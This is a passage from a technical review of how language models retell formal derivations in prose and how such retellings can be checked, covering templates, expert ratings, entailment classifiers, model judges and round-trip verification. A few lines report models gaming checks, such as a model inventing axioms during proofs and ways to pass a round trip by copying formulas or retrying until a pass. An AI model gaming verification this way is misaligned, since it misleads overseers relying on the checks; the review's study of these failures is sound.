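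In the example about moving Programming Fundamentals to semester 4, the explanation generated from the list included three of the eight reasons. It reduced the rules on which courses run in autumn or spring to a remark that university rules "may restrict when certain subjects can be taken". This is sound, but it doesn't tell the student which restriction matters. Even with the links, the explanations omitted about one reason in six on average.

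### Adapting the text to the reader

Shorter text is not always easier to read. Lera-Leri and colleagues measured readability with the Gunning Fog Index, which estimates how many years of formal education a reader needs. Their study-plan explanations scored about 21 years with or without the links, well beyond what a bachelor's student has had. The index is crude, but these scores are a reason to doubt that a language model's text automatically suits its audience.

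In the version of KG-Roar with a specialised chatbot, Llama 2 rewrites the template text and then uses its rewrite to answer the analyst's question. This second step lets it focus on what the analyst wants to know, but also gives it another chance to leave something out. Baldazzi and colleagues include an example about a trader called EGTech. Under the rules, the system accepts an order only if the market is not closed. When asked how EGTech makes a profit, the chatbot lists the size of the position, the opening and closing prices and the profit of $6.90. It says that the order was accepted, but not that this required an open market. An analyst interested in profits doesn't need that condition, but an auditor checking whether the trade was valid does. The chatbot has only the question to tell it what the reader needs, and both readers might word it identically.

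Training the model on the domain can also introduce mistakes. To prepare the chatbot, Baldazzi and colleagues had a language model write questions and answers from the verbalised rules, with placeholders for the companies. Code then filled in the names and numbers. In one of their examples, the answer attributes A's control of C to shares that A *owns* through its subsidiaries, but the rules distinguish owning from controlling, and A owns no shares in C. The placeholders keep the set of questions and answers fairly small, so a person could check all of them before training, as Baldazzi and colleagues suggest, but nobody could check every later conversation this way.

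### The map-summarize framework

*A Map–Summarize Framework for Answer Set Verbalization* (Alviano, Capalbo and Piccolo) compares several ways of dividing this work between code and a model. The input is a set of facts from an answer set solver, which can be a solution, such as a completed Sudoku grid, or an explanation of one. For explanations, a tool called UCOREXPLAIN has already done the extraction and exported facts that describe a graph, with a `node` for each statement and a `link` for each connection between two statements.

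The framework has two phases. The mapping phase turns the facts into pieces of text, called fragments, and the summarizing phase has a language model combine the fragments. An interpreter does the mapping, and there are three kinds:

- The echo interpreter copies the facts as they are, along with any notes on what the predicates mean.
- The language-model interpreter sends the same material to a model, which puts it into words.
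- The template interpreter has code fill in a template for each fact. From `assign((1,2),2)` it produces "Cell (1,2) is assigned value 2."

The designer also chooses a grouping. The interpreter can process all the facts at once, or take one predicate at a time, for example all the `assign` facts and then all the `given` facts. The complete procedure is a composed function:

`f(D) = Sum_σ(Map_I,G(D, V))`

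`D` is the set of facts, and `V` holds a description or template for each predicate. `Map` applies the interpreter `I` to each group in `G` that contains any facts, and puts the resulting fragments in one list. `Sum` gives this list to the language model after an instruction `σ`, such as to summarize the derivation in a few sentences. Different choices produce six strategies:

| Strategy | Interpreter | Grouping | Information on predicates | Model calls | BLEU |
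|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S0 | Echo | All at once | None, and no examples in the instruction | 1 | 0.15 |
| S1 | Echo | All at once | None | 1 | 0.17 |
| S2 | Echo | All at once | Descriptions | 1 | 0.34 |
| S3 | Language model | All at once | Descriptions | 2 | 0.20 |
| S4 | Language model | By predicate | Descriptions | One per predicate, plus 1 | 0.34 |
| S5 | Template | By predicate | Templates | 1 | 0.35 |

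All six end with a call to the model, so S5 guarantees the wording of the fragments but not of the text the user reads. Grouping by predicate also separates facts that belong together in the derivation, because it puts the sentences about nodes in one block and those about links in another. The model then has to reconstruct the order of the argument from the links.

BLEU, in the last column, measures how many short sequences of words a text shares with a reference text. The scores are for the model Mistral 3 on requests to a fashion shop's assistant, each with a reference sentence. By this measure, the model gets much closer to the expected wording when given the meanings of the predicates. Alviano and colleagues also report that S0 and S1 often left out important values.

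But BLEU can't show whether a text is faithful, because it compares the text with a reference text, not with the facts. In the company-control example, "A owns 62% of C" is false, but it would score well against the true sentence "B owns 62% of C" because the two share most of their word sequences. A correct explanation in different words can score badly. Judging whether a rewritten explanation is faithful requires a score that compares it with the derivation.

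Alviano and colleagues therefore also had seven researchers with expertise in answer set programming compare S2 and S5 on 15 sets of Sudoku explanations. The researchers didn't know which strategy had produced which text. One explanation, for instance, had to convey that a cell can't contain a 2 because the puzzle already has a 2 in the same row.

| Measure | S2, descriptions in the prompt | S5, templates |
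|---|---|---|
| Faithful to the facts | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Correct | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Unclear | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Incorrect | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Clarity, from 1 to 5 | 3.41 | 3.78 |
| Preferred | 28% | 46% |

Templates did better on every measure, but the evidence is modest. If every expert rated every set, each strategy received 105 ratings, and the difference in faithfulness is about six ratings. Alviano and colleagues report no significance test. The experts agreed well on correctness (0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), less on faithfulness (0.59) and not much on clarity (0.34). The near tie between S2 and S5 on BLEU doesn't contradict the experts' preference for S5, because BLEU was measured on shop requests and the experts judged Sudoku explanations.

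With S5, the experts rated 92% of the explanations correct but only 79% faithful. An explanation is "faithful" if the facts support it, which this report calls sound. Some explanations were presumably right about Sudoku but included something that the solver's facts didn't contain. A model that has seen thousands of Sudoku puzzles can easily do this, but it would be less likely to be right about an unfamiliar set of company rules. The test did not measure completeness, so the experts could have given full marks to an explanation that omitted half the reasons.

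### Why not use templates alone?

The table of "Since …, then …" sentences shows why pure templates read badly. Almost every intermediate conclusion appears twice, once after "then" and again after "Since" when the next rule uses it. Trivial steps get as much space as important ones, and nothing indicates which shareholding matters most. People make these choices fairly easily when they write explanations, but a programmer has to work out rules for making them.

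Ranta quotes three common objections to rule-based rendering: that the text is rigid, that the systems are hard to build, and that each formal language needs its own system. His answer is Informath, which converts several formal languages into a common one and uses a library that covers the basic grammar of about 40 natural languages. To use it for a new area of mathematics, someone mostly has to supply the vocabulary. Ranta still calls fluency a genuine research problem.

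The work needed to turn a derivation into text depends largely on how varied the reasoner's steps are. Eight kinds of template sentence cover all the constraints in the degree planner, and three glossary entries cover company control. Lean has many commands, and each can do different things depending on the context. Hattori and colleagues say that identifying all the cases and writing examples for them is "extremely time-consuming".

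Someone also has to maintain the wording. In KG-Roar, the threshold in the text comes directly from the rule, so changing it from 0.5 to 0.6 in the rule would also change the sentences, but a new predicate would need a new entry. With xclingo, as Eiter and colleagues explain, programmers can attach a message to each rule in words that suit the end user. These messages read better, but they can become wrong if someone edits a rule and forgets to update its message, a problem Swartout described in 1983.

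A system can produce fluent text without a language model at the end. In *Template-based Explainable Inference over High-Stakes Financial Knowledge Graphs*, Colombo and Ceri (2025) analyse the rules in advance and prepare text for each pattern of reasoning. They report that the quality is comparable to a language model's and that completeness is guaranteed. For a four-step derivation about company control, a model adds little that a somewhat better template couldn't. A model is most useful when a derivation is long and nobody has worked out how to condense it, but those are also the cases in which GPT-4o left out the most reasons when it was given only a list.

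## What do language models get wrong when retelling a proof?

A model that retells a proof already has the answer and every step behind it, but it can still make at least five kinds of mistakes. The table illustrates each with a faulty sentence about an example in which company A owns 56% of company B, B owns 62% of company C, and owning more than half of a company's shares gives control of it.

| Error | Faulty sentence | Problem |
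|---|---|---|
| Leaving out a needed premise | "A controls C because A controls B." | It omits B's stake in C |
| Changing a logical relation | "A can control C only through B." | Under the rules, A could also buy a majority of C directly |
| Adding outside knowledge | "A controls C, so it can appoint C's directors." | The rules don't mention directors |
| Changing the strength of a claim | "A probably controls C." | The derivation leaves no doubt |
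| Stressing the wrong step | "A controls C because it controls more than half of C's shares." | It is true, but it almost repeats the conclusion |

A retelling is incomplete if it leaves out a premise, and unsound if it changes a relation, adds a fact, or makes a claim stronger or weaker than in the proof. A sound and complete retelling can still have poor emphasis, which makes the one step the reader needs hard to find. In a short text, poor emphasis usually leads to omissions, because the model has to drop whatever it doesn't stress.

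Some evaluations would miss a premise that the retelling leaves out. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026) has a model mark each faulty passage in a text and label it as incorrect, not checkable, misleading or other, but a missing premise leaves no passage to mark.

### Choosing the steps that matter

*ProofTeller* (Jobanputra, Kovtunova and colleagues, 2025) tested nine language models on 150 proofs from automated reasoners, 50 in each of three domains. The biology proofs classify laboratory cell lines, the recipe proofs show things such as that a bread is vegan, and the drone proofs explain warnings during a flight. The intended readers were a tenth-grade student for biology, a sixth-grade student for recipes and a pilot for drones.

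The models picked up to three steps that contributed most to the conclusion, summarised the proof, and wrote the reader a message of no more than 15 to 20 words. Two graduate students did the same tasks after practising on 30 of the proofs and getting feedback from an expert.

To compare the choices of steps, Jobanputra and colleagues measured how far each step lies from the conclusion. The depth `d(v)` of a step `v` is the length of the longest path from the final conclusion back to `v`. Dividing by the greatest depth in the proof gives a number between 0 (the conclusion) and 1 (the deepest given fact), and the score for a set of `k` chosen steps is the average:

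`d̂(v) = d(v) / max d(u)`, where `u` ranges over all steps in the proof

`d̄(S) = (d̂(s₁) + … + d̂(s_k)) / k`

In the company-control proof, the longest path runs from `Control(A, C)` back to `Owns(A, B, 0.56)`, which has depth 4. The other shareholding, `Owns(B, C, 0.62)`, has depth 2. Picking the two shareholdings gives (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75, and picking the last two steps gives (0 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.125.

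The students' choices had a mean depth of about 0.4 and came from almost every level of the proofs. Most models chose facts close to the conclusion. The gap was widest for drones, where the students' mean was at least 0.5. SmolLM3-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, came closest to the students' overall mean, but it sometimes picked the conclusion as a reason for itself. The mean can hide this error, because choosing the conclusion and the deepest fact gives a mean depth of 0.5.

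One drone proof shows why depth matters. The reasoner inferred a risk of physical damage from an imbalance. That risk and a damaged rotor lead to a warning of drone damage, which leads to a general warning and then to a warning of level 5. In its message to the pilot, SmolLM3-3B wrote that the drone "was flagged as warning of drone damage" and that this had triggered level 5. It retold the last few steps and omitted the cause. The human-written message named the propeller and said that the drone was unbalanced. The students never picked a step that contained the warning level in any of the 50 drone proofs.

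The instructions may explain part of this difference. The models had to identify which steps "contribute the most in deriving the final conclusion", and the prompt didn't mention the pilot until the third task. Logically, the last step is as necessary as any other. The students had also needed the expert's feedback to agree on their choices, and the models got no feedback or examples for this task.

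Jobanputra and colleagues then had an expert rate messages for 20 drone cases in which a model had picked steps near the conclusion. Average appropriateness ratings ranged from 2.5 out of 5 for Llama 3.3 70B to 4.2 for Mistral 3.2. Many messages gave the warning level without a cause. The expert didn't rate comparable messages based on deeper steps, which weakens the evidence that picking steps near the conclusion made the messages worse. Mistral's score also suggests that a model can pick poor steps and still write a reasonable message.

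### How people rated the retellings

Five people used a 1-to-5 scale to rate the summaries and messages written by four models and by the students. As in the Sudoku test, "faithfulness" means soundness. Coverage is close to completeness for the summaries, but a message needed to include only the main conclusion and one main reason.

| Writer | Summary: faithfulness | Summary: coverage | Message: faithfulness | Message: coverage |
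|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.76 | 3.65 | 3.67 | 3.69 |
| Mistral 3.2 24B | 3.86 | 4.63 | 4.11 | 4.19 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4.00 | 4.60 | 4.24 | 4.33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.00 | 3.84 | 4.44 | 3.46 |
| Students | 4.80 | 4.80 | 4.96 | 4.47 |

For faithfulness, the students' summaries scored 4.80 and the models' scored between 3.76 and 4.00. The students' messages scored 4.96 and the models' scored between 3.67 and 4.44. Under the scoring guide, a 4 means minor paraphrasing, a 3 means several weakly supported statements, and a 2 means a misstated key fact. An average of 4 could therefore come from texts that are all slightly inexact, or from mostly perfect texts and a few that are badly wrong, which would be much worse for a user.

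Llama 3.3 70B's messages had the highest faithfulness of any model's, and the lowest coverage. One of them was just "Cell derivation from Mus musculus" (the house mouse). A message with very little content has few chances to be wrong, so a system optimised only for soundness might produce messages like this one.

The raters agreed closely about the faithfulness of summaries (0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement) but much less about their coverage (0.44). Even people who can see the proof don't fully agree on which steps a summary needs.

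When raters explained their low scores, they noted that Llama 3.1 8B repeatedly wrote "equivalent" where the proof showed that one class was part of another. For example, one biology proof shows that RMUG-S, a line of cells from a human ovarian tumour, is a type of immortal human cell line. If the two were equivalent, every immortal human cell line would be RMUG-S. BLEU and similar measures placed this model's summaries among the best, while the raters gave them the lowest scores for faithfulness.

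A changed relation can be much harder to notice. In the study-plan example, the degree requires one of two programming courses before Operating Systems Programming. Lera-Leri and colleagues print an explanation in which both courses, called "these subjects", need to be completed first, which turns "or" into "and". The conclusion still holds because both courses run only in spring, but a student who had passed one of them might take the other unnecessarily.

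### Retelling single rules

Rules are shorter than proofs, and models retell them more accurately. *Rule2Text* (Shirvani-Mahdavi, Wingfield and colleagues, 2025) used a program called AMIE to find rules in Freebase, a large knowledge graph. One such rule is that if an accommodation is a luxury resort, its price range is high-end. Three annotators rated models' explanations of 100 rules for correctness, which meant including every part of the rule in the right logical order. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 4.67 out of 5, GPT-4o mini 4.45 and GPT-3.5 Turbo 4.28.

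All three models scored slightly lower on rules with three parts than on rules with two. Gemini's score fell from 4.80 to 4.61. Freebase sometimes joins two relation names into one long label, and these labels caused more trouble for the weaker model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. With a plain prompt, it scored 3.63 on rules containing joined names and 4.04 on rules with ordinary relations. When the prompt also gave the types of the entities and asked for step-by-step reasoning, its scores were 4.10 and 4.40, while Gemini's were 4.63 and 4.70. These rules have at most three parts, though, while the drone proofs in ProofTeller have between 9 and 59 steps.

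Additions outnumbered omissions because the rules contained so little to leave out. With the plain prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo missed an average of 0.06 entities per explanation and added 0.22 that weren't in the rule. Shirvani-Mahdavi and colleagues traced most additions to the long labels, which the model tried to explain by adding entities or relations.

Gemini occasionally added a different kind of outside knowledge by noting that the rule was "likely flawed". The note doesn't belong in a faithful retelling, but it may well be right, because AMIE kept rules whose conclusions held in as few as 10% of the cases in the data that met their conditions.

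That low threshold also makes it easy to overstate a rule. Gemini's version of the resort rule was "Luxury resorts are in the high-end price range", which reads like a general truth. The same sentence could describe a rule that held for nearly every luxury resort or for one in ten. Annotators saw only the rule, an example and the explanation, so they couldn't tell whether the sentence was too strong for the data.

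Language models can also make claims too narrow. In *Rule2Text*, Shirvani-Mahdavi and Li (2025) had Gemini infer the entity types in each rule from three random examples. For one rule about sports tournaments, all three examples came from tennis, and Gemini concluded that the rule was about tennis players, though it covers professional athletes in general. A translator given a rule and one worked case could make the same mistake.

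Both studies also had models rate the explanations, with mixed results. In the first, the rank correlation between the models' ratings and the annotators' scores ranged from 0.22 to 0.53, depending on which model wrote the text and which judged it. It was lowest when GPT-4o mini judged Gemini's explanations, most of which the annotators had scored highly, leaving little variation for a judge to match. In the later study, which averaged three ratings from Gemini, the correlation was 0.69. Agreement on the scores themselves was lower, at 0.59 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

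### Explaining question-answering components

Some question-answering systems pass a question through a series of components. One might find the names in the question, another match them to entries in a knowledge graph, and another write the query. In *Towards LLM-Generated Explanations for Component-Based Knowledge Graph Question Answering Systems* (2025), Schiese, Perevalov and Both had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 explain what each component requested and what it returned. Three experts compared these explanations with text generated from templates.

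The models were clearly better than the templates at explaining requests. Their explanations scored between 4.50 and 4.72 out of 5 for correctness, compared with 3.67 for the templates. But each of those templates was a fixed text with no gaps for the details of the request. The templates for returned data had gaps for the actual values, and the models' advantage disappeared. The templates scored 3.70, GPT-4 3.71 and GPT-3.5 3.59.

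One explanation of returned data contained three errors. The model reported an item's identification number as its confidence score, invented an entry in the knowledge graph, and left out the position of the name in the question. The wrong confidence score is probably the most dangerous error, because a reader expects a number there and has no reason to doubt it. Schiese and colleagues rated this explanation 4 out of 6. They counted a repeated error only once, so their ratings understate the problem when a model makes the same mistake for every item in a list.

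The example in the prompt could affect scores more than the choice of model. For one type of data, GPT-4 averaged 5.02 out of 6 when the example showed a different type and 6.00 when it showed the same type. Switching from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 never raised the average that much in the tests with a single example.

### Which errors shrink as models improve?

Most of these tests used models that were small or are now old. Evidence about stronger models comes mainly from related tasks, and it suggests that some kinds of error will become rarer much faster than others.

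Crude mismatches between an explanation and the facts are the errors most likely to disappear as models improve. In *Decodable but Not Faithful*, Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026) trained models no larger than GPT-2, a 2019 model, to write explanations of code that included a claim a program could check. The claims were correct, but the fluent prose around them described unrelated algorithms. Current models rarely fail this badly. Still, a correct verdict or number in an explanation doesn't guarantee that the rest is right.

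Changed logical relations probably become rarer too. In *AIProver* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 wrote prose versions of more than 58,000 computer-checked theorems and their proofs. A second model compared each draft with the original, and Claude revised the draft until the second model accepted it. *AIProver* argues that translating formal proofs into prose is much more reliable than formalisation, because a formal proof states every assumption, while ordinary prose leaves many for the reader to fill in. According to *FaithSieve* (2026), formalisation can drop assumptions, change the objects, reverse an implication or weaken the claim.

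*AIProver* reports that the remaining failures in the prose are mostly omissions and paraphrases that depart from the original meaning. Omissions therefore persist even in a strong model under favourable conditions. Claude was asked for text from which a reader could reconstruct the formal proof, so it didn't have to decide what to leave out, as it would when writing for a drone pilot, who doesn't need that much detail.

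The evidence on outside knowledge is mixed. In *DISSOLVR* (2026), a language model explains the predictions of a program that estimates how well substances dissolve. *DISSOLVR* tested these explanations by replacing the trained program with one whose settings were random, which changed the evidence given to the language model but not the prompt. Across 30 cases, the two sets of explanations agreed very little, so the model was evidently using the evidence and not just reciting general chemistry, though it may still have added outside knowledge. A more capable model has more knowledge it could add. Its additions are also more likely to be true, as some of those in the Sudoku explanations presumably were, so they are less harmful but harder to spot.

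Newer models have sometimes been worse than older ones at preserving the strength of a claim. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original research texts. They looked for changes such as turning a result about a study's participants into a general claim like "parental warmth is protective". The odds of such broad claims were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries by human experts.

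Among the models that Peters and Chin-Yee tested, the newer ones tended to overgeneralise more. Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralised 69% to 73% of the time, depending on the prompt, while the Claude models did so at most 20% of the time. Asking for accuracy made models overgeneralise more. The differences between developers suggest that training matters at least as much as general ability. The models date from March 2025 or earlier, and research papers are much looser than proofs, so the rates themselves may not hold for newer models or for proofs.

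Misjudging what matters is the error that better logic alone is least likely to fix. *CrowdMath* (2026) asked six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to label the role of 275 posts in online discussions of mathematical proofs. Their F1 scores ranged from 0.33 to 0.42, where 1 is perfect. Most models often labelled the post that completed a proof as mere progress. The posts were informal and written by people, so this is only indirect evidence about formal derivations.

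*AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) reports related complaints from some mathematicians about proofs that models write themselves. They find these proofs hard to interpret and say that they dwell on trivial details. The complaints came in a year when models made a series of breakthroughs in mathematics, so a model can evidently be very good at proving things without presenting them well.

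Which step of a derivation matters most depends on the reader. The pilot needs to know about the rotor, but a programmer who suspects an error in the warning rules needs the steps that the students ignored. The derivation doesn't include this information, so a model has to get it from its instructions or guess. Current models may do much better than those in ProofTeller if the prompt names the reader and explains what the reader has to decide. Someone still has to write that prompt, and no reasoner can prove that it describes the reader's needs correctly.

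## How can the text be checked against the derivation?

Soundness and completeness are strict standards, and a long explanation will often fall slightly short of one of them. Two fractions measure by how much:

`soundness = claims the derivation supports / all claims in the text`

`completeness = needed steps the text states / all needed steps`

They correspond to precision and recall, which measure the quality of search results. Precision is the share of the returned pages that are relevant, and recall is the share of all relevant pages that the search finds.

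The company-control explanation is short enough to score by hand. Baldazzi and colleagues' template text for A and C contains eight distinct statements, or units. The table compares Llama 2's rewrite of that text with the shorter, 29-word alternative given earlier.

| | Unit | Llama 2's rewrite | Shorter alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A owns 0.56 of B | Stated | Stated |
| 2 | A controls 0.56 of B via B | Missing | Missing |
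| 3 | 0.56 is higher than 0.5 | Missing | Stated |
| 4 | A controls B | Stated | Stated |
| 5 | B owns 0.62 of C | Stated | Stated |
| 6 | A controls 0.62 of C via B | Stated | Missing |
| 7 | 0.62 is higher than 0.5 | Stated | Stated |
| 8 | A controls C | Stated | Stated |

Llama 2's rewrite states six units, leaves out two and adds nothing false. Its soundness is 6/6, or 1, and its completeness is 6/8, or 0.75. These scores are slightly generous, because they don't account for the word "effectively" and depend on reading "the percentage" in the last sentence as 0.62. A stricter scorer could decide that the text never clearly states unit 7, which would lower completeness to 5/8.

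The shorter alternative also scores 0.75, although it is the better explanation. It leaves out units 2 and 6, which are bookkeeping, while Llama 2's rewrite leaves out the comparison that explains why 56% is enough. If only the other six units count as needed, the alternative scores 6/6 and Llama 2's rewrite 5/6. Calculating completeness therefore requires first deciding which steps a reader needs.

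A changed fact lowers both fractions. If Llama 2 had written that A owns 0.62 of C, soundness would have fallen to 5/6 and completeness to 5/8. In a long text, though, one false claim barely affects the score, even if it is the conclusion. A text with 50 claims, of which only the conclusion is false, would still have a soundness of 0.98.

### Matching names and numbers

Thousands of texts are too many to score by hand, so developers use automatic checks. The simplest check uses ordinary code to list the names and numbers in the derivation and in the text, then compare the lists. The code has to treat 56% and 0.56 as the same number. It then catches mistyped figures and invented companies quickly, with few false alarms.

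This check misses most other errors. Llama 2's rewrite passes because 0.5 appears in it, though only once. "A owns 62% of C" also passes, because the derivation contains A, C and 0.62. The identification number that a model reported as a confidence score in the question-answering study would pass too, because that number was in the data.

BLEU misses such errors too. *Autonomous Evaluation of LLMs for Truth Maintenance and Reasoning Tasks* (Karia, Bramblett and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a sentence still scores 0.74 out of 1 after "not" is inserted before "raining".

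### Entailment classifiers

An entailment classifier, a neural network that estimates whether one sentence follows from another, can check a language model's rewrite of template text in both directions. The language model has added nothing if the rewrite follows from the template text, and it has lost nothing if the template text follows from the rewrite.

Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, used this test to compare rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law with language models' restatements of them. They counted two texts as equivalent only if the classifier gave entailment a probability of at least 0.7 in both directions and contradiction less than 0.2. The restatements were often wordier than the originals, and the classifier tended to treat the extra words as extra conditions, even when the meaning was the same.

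Such classifiers also tend to classify sentences with many words in common as agreeing. This is a serious flaw here, because "A owns 62% of C" and "B owns 62% of C" differ by one letter.

Even a perfect classifier would miss Llama 2's main omission, that 0.56 is higher than 0.5, because any text entails a fact of arithmetic. If the three control rules were also assumed, the two shareholdings alone would entail the whole derivation. Entailment shows whether a reader could in principle work out the missing steps, but an explanation should save the reader that work. The test is therefore better suited to checking soundness than completeness.

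### A second model as judge

A developer can also ask another language model whether the text matches the derivation. This model can handle loose wording and identify errors. The checker in *FaithSieve*, for example, scores the premises, conclusion and overall meaning separately, lists missing assumptions and suggests a correction.

*FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) tested judges on 2,000 pairs of an English sentence and a logical formula. Half of the formulas were correct, and each of the others contained one deliberate error, such as a reversed implication. The best judge, Qwen2.5-7B, accepted 98.8% of the correct formulas but rejected only 49.9% of the wrong ones. A majority vote of three models rejected even fewer of the wrong ones, 26.8%.

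These sentences were long, with seven to ten predicates each. On the shorter sentences of another benchmark, Qwen rejected 97.8% of the wrong formulas, but also about a fifth of the correct ones. All three judges were small models from 2024, and current ones would probably do much better.

Stronger models can still miss errors, however. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, had models formalise premises and then prove conclusions from them. DeepSeek-R1 mistranslated premises in ways that a judge model did not detect. GPT-5 invented axioms while proving, which was easier to catch because comparing the two stages revealed them.

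A judge may also share the translator's background knowledge. If both models have learned that a controlling shareholder can usually appoint directors, the judge may accept a sentence about directors that has no basis in the rules. *Rule2Text* found loose agreement between models' and annotators' ratings, which is another reason for caution.

### The round trip

A round trip replaces the judge's opinion with a formal comparison. Karia and colleagues use it to test how well language models preserve meaning, in four steps:

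1. A model renders a formula in English.
2. The program clears the model's context, so the model no longer has the formula.
3. The model formalises its own English text.
4. A theorem prover or solver tests whether the old and new formulas are equivalent.

Their example is the formula `p1 ∧ p2 ∧ p1`, where `∧` means "and", `p1` stands for "it is raining today" and `p2` for "it was sunny yesterday". The model might write "The weather status was sunny yesterday whilst it is raining today", which drops the repetition and changes the order. Translating this back into logic gives `p1 ∧ p2`. The two formulas look different, but the prover confirms that one is true exactly when the other is.

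To check whether two formulas are equivalent, the prover searches for a situation in which one is true and the other false. If there is none, the formulas are equivalent. Otherwise, the prover can return the situation as a counterexample. In the study-plan explanation that turned "or" into "and", the derivation requires `P1 ∨ P2` (one course or the other), but the text would translate back into logic as `P1 ∧ P2`. The counterexample is a student who has passed only one of the courses, and the text would mislead that student.

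The search isn't guaranteed to finish, because no program can decide equivalence for every pair of formulas in first-order logic (logic with "for all" and "there exists"). This seldom matters in practice. Only 0.66% of Karia and colleagues' results involved a timeout, and Amrollahi and colleagues' solver answered every query in under a second.

Karia and colleagues tested 17 models on formulas that a program had generated. When a formula had more than 20 logical operators, no model preserved its meaning even half of the time, often because the model misread which parts belonged together. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so these rates are out of date, but the trouble with long formulas is still a reason to translate a derivation one step at a time.

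### What should the prover compare?

Suppose a developer sends the solver the whole company-control derivation as one formula, with the eight units joined by "and". The solver has arithmetic built in, so the formula means the same with or without "0.56 is higher than 0.5". Llama 2's rewrite would fail because it omits unit 2, though that omission hardly matters to a reader. The counterexample would not show that the comparison is also missing. If the solver also had the control rules as background knowledge, it could derive unit 2 from unit 1, and the rewrite would pass.

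Comparing the units one by one solves this problem. The program formalises each claim in the text and looks for a matching unit in the derivation. Unmatched claims lower the soundness score, and unmatched units lower the completeness score. The shorter alternative loses completeness points for omitting units 2 and 6 unless someone has marked them as optional.

### Why a pass can mislead

A false pass occurs when the text is wrong but the original formula comes back anyway. Karia and colleagues give its probability as:

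`(1 − p_I) × (1 − p_A) × p_H`

Here `p_I` is the probability that the model renders the formula correctly, and `p_A` is the probability that it formalises the text correctly. `p_H` is the probability that, given a wrong text, translating it back produces a formula equivalent to the original by chance. If `p_I` and `p_A` are 0.9 and `p_H` is 0.1, false passes make up 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000 round trips.

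Getting the original formula back after translating the text into formal notation is reassuring only if errors in the two translations are unrelated. A model that reads `Owns(x, y, s)` backwards, as "y owns s of x", would render `Owns(A, B, 0.56)` as "B owns 0.56 of A", then turn that sentence back into `Owns(A, B, 0.56)`. The errors cancel, so every false sentence of this kind passes. Using a different model to translate back makes this less likely, though models with similar training may share the misreading.

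The return model can also fill in what the text left out. It needs a list of the available predicates to formalise a text, and names such as `Owns` and `Control` are strong clues to the missing content. The model might add a missing comparison with 0.5 based on how company control usually works, so that an incomplete text produces a complete formula. Developers can test for this by deleting a condition from a good text and checking whether it reappears in the formula.

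A cruder way to pass the check is to copy the formula into the text. If the text contained `Control(A, C)`, the formula could be recovered perfectly, but most readers would learn nothing. Karia and colleagues therefore used scripts to make sure that the English contained no pieces of the formula.

Amrollahi and colleagues start with a legal rule in English rather than a derivation. Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2 formalises the rule, restates the formula in English, and formalises the restatement. If the model drops a condition in the first step, the restatement and the second formula will lack it too, so the two formulas will agree but both be wrong. A check that starts from a derivation avoids this problem, because the derivation itself is the standard.

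After repairs, the entailment classifier still flagged about 16% of the rules that passed the round trip as changed in meaning. The classifier is noisy, so this figure is not an error rate. But it flagged rules that failed the round trip 1.4 to 2.5 times as often, so passing is evidence, though not proof, that a rule kept its meaning.

### Why a failure may lie in the return leg

When a round trip fails, the text may still be correct, because the model may have misread it when translating it back. Misreading is probably the more common cause of failure. *AIProver* argued that formalising ordinary prose is harder than putting a formal proof into prose.

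In Clark and Katz's experiment, only 0.9% of the correct long formulas survived a round trip in a majority vote of the three small models. But when the same models formalised the benchmark's own English sentences, which were correct, only 23.1% of their formulas matched the reference, so even a flawless translation into English would usually have failed the check.

Translating the text back into formulas is harder in specialised subjects. In *A Trust-Centric Neuro-Symbolic Architecture for Verifiable Large Language Model Claims*, Farrugia and Dingli (2026) measured how closely one model's formulas matched the correct ones. The model scored 0.853 on a general logic benchmark and 0.479 on claims about drug interactions. A hospital that checked its explanations this way might get many false alarms.

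With the stronger models that Amrollahi and colleagues used, between 44.7% and 67.1% of the legal rules passed on the first attempt. The rules that still failed after every repair often contained exceptions, nested combinations of "and" and "or", or a limit that depended on something else. Some needed a concept that had no predicate in the formal vocabulary, so the model chose one substitute when translating the rule and another when translating it back.

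To repair a failed trip, a program has to identify which leg went wrong. Amrollahi and colleagues asked a model to examine the legs in order and stop at the first error. GPT-5.2 chose the first leg in 83% of cases for traffic rules and 97% for wildlife rules. When they asked it to consider all the legs together, it chose the first leg in only 9% and 16% of cases. The order of the instructions evidently influenced its choice more than the errors did. Using Claude for the diagnosis, with GPT-5.2 still doing the translation and repairs, raised the final pass rate from 82.7% to 90.7% for traffic and from 78.9% to 94.7% for wildlife.

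Formalising the text twice is another way to tell whether an error lies in the translation or the reasoning. *SymDiag* (Cui, Zhang et al., 2026) does this with chains of thought. It translates each step into Prolog twice, once directly and once after restating the step more strictly to expose hidden assumptions. If the two versions differ widely, the program treats the translation, rather than the reasoning, as the likely source of error.

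Before this audit, 46.6% of runs failed, with translation errors accounting for 20.1 percentage points. After three rounds of feedback, translation errors had almost disappeared and 81.4% of runs passed. The same idea gives a rule of thumb for checking a rendering. If two independent back-translations of the text disagree with each other, the error is probably in the back-translation. If they agree with each other but not with the derivation, the error is more likely in the text.

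*SymDiag* then tests whether each step follows from the previous ones, and can produce a counterexample or point to a missing premise. On 240 reasoning traces that people had checked, it scored an F1 of 70.7 out of 100 for telling sound reasoning from flawed, higher than a model judge and the other methods compared.

But a text can give a valid argument that differs from the one the system used. "A controls B and B controls C, so A controls C" is valid under the control rules, but the derivation uses the shares that A controls via B and never the fact that B controls C. Only a comparison with the derivation would reveal this mismatch, because the text's own logic is sound.

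Each new attempt at the return leg gives a wrong text another chance to pass by luck, so a program that retries until something passes will let through more wrong texts than the false-pass formula implies.

### A return leg without a language model

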